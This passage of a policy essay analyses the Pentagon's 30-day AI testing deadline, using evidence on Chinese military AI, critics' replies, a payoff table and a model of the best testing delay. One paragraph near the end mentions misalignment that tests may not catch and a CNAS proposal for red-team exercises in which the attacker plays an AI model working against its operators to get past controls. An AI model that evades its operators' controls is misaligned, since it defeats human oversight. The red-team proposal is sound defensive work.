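This is plausible, but it supports frequent updates more than short tests. Suppose each update makes a force 3 percent more effective. After two years, a force that updates every month is 2.03 times as effective as when it started, while one that updates every three months is only 1.27 times as effective. If the monthly force tests each update for 30 days before using it, and new updates still arrive every month, it is always one update behind and is 1.97 times as effective after two years. That is about 3 percent less than without the tests, and the percentage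 gap does not grow over time.

Each test slows the whole development cycle if engineers have to see how one update performs in the field before they can start on the next. Drone swarm tactics may well be developed this way, but commercial models are not, since vendors release them on their own schedule.

The fourth premise is the most persuasive. In Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, a transcript of House testimony from May, Stanley recalls that intelligence analysts in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars spent 16-hour days searching drone video for tiny anomalies. Exhausted people miss things, so a flawed AI system should be compared with a tired analyst, not a perfect one. The Decoder mentions a Navy AI program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If the plans are as good as before, every week without that program wastes a lot of skilled work.

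Even if all four premises are true, they show only that delay does harm. Hegseth's conclusion needs a fifth premise, that delay does more harm than the failures that testing would prevent. He has not published an estimate of either harm.

### What is known about China

The third premise is mainly about China. FPRI argues that China's military progress in AI is more a contest to adopt technology than to invent it. Chinese military writers describe three overlapping phases of modernization: mechanization, "informatization" and now "intelligentization". In this latest phase, they expect better decisions and faster kill chains to determine who wins.

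China spreads AI through "military-civil fusion". The state steers universities, laboratories and companies with both civilian and military customers toward defense needs, and makes it easier to contract with them. The military can then buy commercial technology, such as a language model, adapt it, and spread it through follow-on contracts and experiments with doctrine.

The most systematic evidence comes from a CSET study, summarized by FPRI, of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded from January 2023 through December 2024. State-owned companies and defense research institutes are central to this market, but many less traditional vendors also win contracts. The Decoder, summarizing Georgetown research on Chinese procurement documents, lists tests of AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defense, ship tracking, deepfake disinformation, and finding targets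 on land, at sea and in space. According to CNAS, the military also wants to use Chinese language models throughout its command and intelligence systems.

This is good evidence that China is not waiting, but it doesn't show that China is moving faster than the United States. A contract notice shows that the military bought something, but not whether any unit uses the product, whether it works, or how long the tests took. In open sources, FPRI found no single Chinese counterpart to the pace-setting projects, although state-directed projects and competitions serve a similar purpose.

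Spending figures are also inconclusive. Stanley told the House subcommittee that China had invested more than $300 billion in energy and computing for AI, and that the AI industry's capital spending on infrastructure exceeded $400 billion in 2025. The two figures cover different things, and he gave no period for the Chinese one, but they hardly suggest that the United States is falling behind.

A lead in models may also be short-lived. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the logic of the public models those systems are built on. They usually do this by distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Hegseth conceded at Starbase that rivals can do this. The risk of copying is a reason to use a new model while it is still ahead. But if a rival can have something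 similar within months, a lasting advantage has to come from what is harder to copy, such as operational data and trained people, and the 30-day rule improves neither.

### The replies

Kane and Chaudhry reply that advantage goes to the military that adopts a technology most widely rather than the one that fields the most advanced version first. FPRI, which is much more favorable to the strategy, also treats wide adoption as central and credits Hegseth with pursuing it. But FPRI emphasizes barriers to adoption that leaders can remove by order, while Kane and Chaudhry emphasize the policies, workforce and infrastructure that the department has yet to build.

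Stanley's history of Maven partly supports both. He blamed fragmented systems and poor connections between them, but also said real progress took "better processes and better teams", with engineers working alongside troops. By his account, Maven took nine years to reach the form it had in the Iran war.

GenAI.mil has spread widely, but most people do not seem to use it much. Michael told the subcommittee that 1.4 million people had used it in five months and entered more than 69 million prompts, according to the Rev transcript. That is about 49 prompts per person, or ten a month. Some staff surely use it constantly, so many others must have tried it a few times and stopped. The Decoder's figure of 1.5 million *daily* users in June is hard to reconcile with Michael's numbers, since the prompts averaged only about 460,000 a day.

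Critics also reply that unreliable systems lose users' trust. CNAS expects trust to become the main limit on military AI as models become more capable. Organizations now restrict what a model can read and do. For example, a planning model would be more useful if it were connected to command systems, but a commander should allow that only with good reason to think the model will do what the staff intend. This is a version of Hicks's argument that safety work speeds up adoption. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise expects predictable systems to give operators confidence.

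The weak point is the assumption that people will not trust a system until it has proved reliable. Automation bias leads people to trust automated systems too much, and CNAS itself sees growing pressure to relax the restrictions. The department might therefore adopt unreliable AI quickly and widely, and notice the problem only after a serious failure.

A third reply is that speed shifts judgment from people to machines. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, argue that AI shortens the time for decisions and filters the information commanders see. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that he wanted to know whether the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting could shrink to "infinitesimally small numbers", which, taken literally, would leave no time for a person to think.

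Annett and Giordano recommend that doctrine specify where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decision. The Navy is moving decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to its *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). People close to the work often understand it best, but they may not see how a failure would affect other units.

The last reply is that racing makes everyone less safe. Annett and Giordano observe that competition can make an institution less tolerant of careful evaluation, and they want war planners to consider how AI affects escalation. An example with invented numbers shows how two sensible rivals could both end up worse off. Each decides whether to cut its tests. A side that cuts alone fields its system first, so it gains 6 points and its rival loses 6. Each cut also makes an accidental clash more likely, which takes 4 points from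 both sides.

| | Rival keeps its tests | Rival cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep our tests** | We get 0, rival gets 0 | We get −10, rival gets 2 |
| **We cut our tests** | We get 2, rival gets −10 | We get −8, rival gets −8 |

Cutting tests leaves us 2 better off whatever the rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both cut and each gets −8, although both would have got 0 by keeping their tests. This partly supports Hegseth, because a country that shows restraint alone does worst. An agreement that each side could verify would help both.

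The result depends on how dangerous the flawed systems are. If each cut in testing harmed both sides by 7 instead of 4, a country would be worse off cutting its tests even if its rival had already done so. The United States should then keep its tests with or without an agreement.

### When waiting is worth it

The disagreement is largely about quantities, so a simple model can help. Suppose each day of delay costs *c*. A serious failure costs *h*, and without testing its probability is *p*. Testing for *t* days reduces the probability to *p*·exp(−*t*/*T*), where *T* reflects how slowly the tests find faults. The total expected cost is:

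C(t) = c·t + h·p·exp(−t/T)

Another day of testing is worthwhile as long as it removes more expected harm than the delay costs. At first, testing removes expected harm at a rate of *hp*/*T* per day, and the rate falls as testers find the more obvious faults. The total cost is lowest when the rate has fallen to *c*, which gives the best delay:

t* = T·ln(hp / cT)

If *c* is larger than *hp*/*T*, the department should not wait at all. With the invented values *h* = 1000, *p* = 0.2 and *T* = 30, testing at first removes about 6.7 units of expected harm a day. A unit could stand for money, lives or some combination.

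| Cost of a day's delay | Best delay | Chance of failure after it | Total cost with no tests | Total cost with 30 days of tests | Total cost with the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 days | 3% | 200 | 104 | 87 |
| 5 | 9 days | 15% | 200 | 224 | 193 |
| 10 | None | 20% | 200 | 374 | 200 |

With these numbers, testing for exactly 30 days is best only if each day of delay costs about 2.5. Hegseth's limit is a maximum, so it does no harm in the second and third rows, where the department should field the model sooner. In the first row, stopping the tests at 30 days raises the total cost from 87 to 104.

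Improving tests helps more than shortening them. If testers could find faults three times as fast (*T* = 10) and each day of delay still added 5 to the total loss, the best delay would rise from 9 days to 14. But the chance of failure would fall from 15 percent to 5 percent, and the total loss from 193 to 119. The department could therefore reduce the conflict between speed and safety by paying for test ranges, realistic tasks and skilled testers. Instead, in 2025 it cut more than half the staff of its independent testing office.

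In the model, tests can also eventually find almost any fault, which misalignment makes doubtful. Suppose faults that no test can find account for 5 percentage points of the initial 20 percent chance of failure. If each day of delay counts as a loss of 1, the best delay falls from 57 days to 48, because tests can achieve less, and the remaining chance of failure rises from 3 percent to 8 percent. More tests won't reduce the risk from undetectable faults, so the department would have to limit the damage those faults cause. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, acts as an AI model working against its operators and tries to get past the controls.

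### One rule for different uses

Even if *p* and *T* stay the same, the best delay varies widely from one use to another. For a tool that drafts office letters, a serious failure might cause a loss of 20. If each day of delay causes a loss of 1, the department should release the tool immediately and fix its faults as users report them. For a targeting tool, a serious failure might cause a loss of 10,000. If each day of delay causes a loss of 5 in peacetime, the best delay is about 78 days.

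If troops are under attack and the harm from each day without the targeting tool rises from 5 to 50, the best delay falls to about 9 days. If the daily harm is above roughly 67, the best delay is zero. So Hegseth's argument can hold even for targeting, if the tool is likely to save many lives right away.

But Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" at all times, which amounts to assuming that delay is as harmful for every command as it is in wartime. That was accurate for Central Command after 28 February, but at a command at peace it would justify skipping tests that there is time to do. Failures are also no less harmful in war, as the deaths at the Minab school show.

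The argument for speed therefore does not by itself justify a single 30-day target for every use. The most plausible defense of a single target is that if offices could ask for exceptions, many would describe their tools as dangerous and go back to year-long approvals. The CDAO would then have to judge hundreds of these claims. A common deadline is also easy to understand, and it pushes testers to look for the worst faults first.

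That defense is reasonable for most of the department's software. But the department could get most of the same benefit by setting a default deadline of 30 days and a longer one for tools that influence the use of force, unless a commander in combat asks for a tool sooner. This would leave little room to argue about exceptions, because most offices have nothing to do with targeting.

The department needs estimates of both risks to set such deadlines well, but so far its public measures mostly concern speed. Inkstick complains that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, "not by reliability or performance". That is too strong, since Hegseth also asked for a measure of mission impact. But the Navy's main metric, "mean time to effect", is the time from collecting new data to producing a military result. A strike on the wrong building would score as well as an equally fast strike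 on the right one, unless someone also counts errors.

FPRI suggests adding "rollback time" to the department's metrics, presumably meaning how long a unit needs to return to the previous version when an update fails. The measure would suit a military that updates its AI often, because a quick rollback limits the damage from a faulty model and so makes it safer to field the next one early. A quick rollback could limit almost all of the harm from an office chatbot, but it would help much less with targeting, where the first error may kill people before anyone knows the model is faulty.
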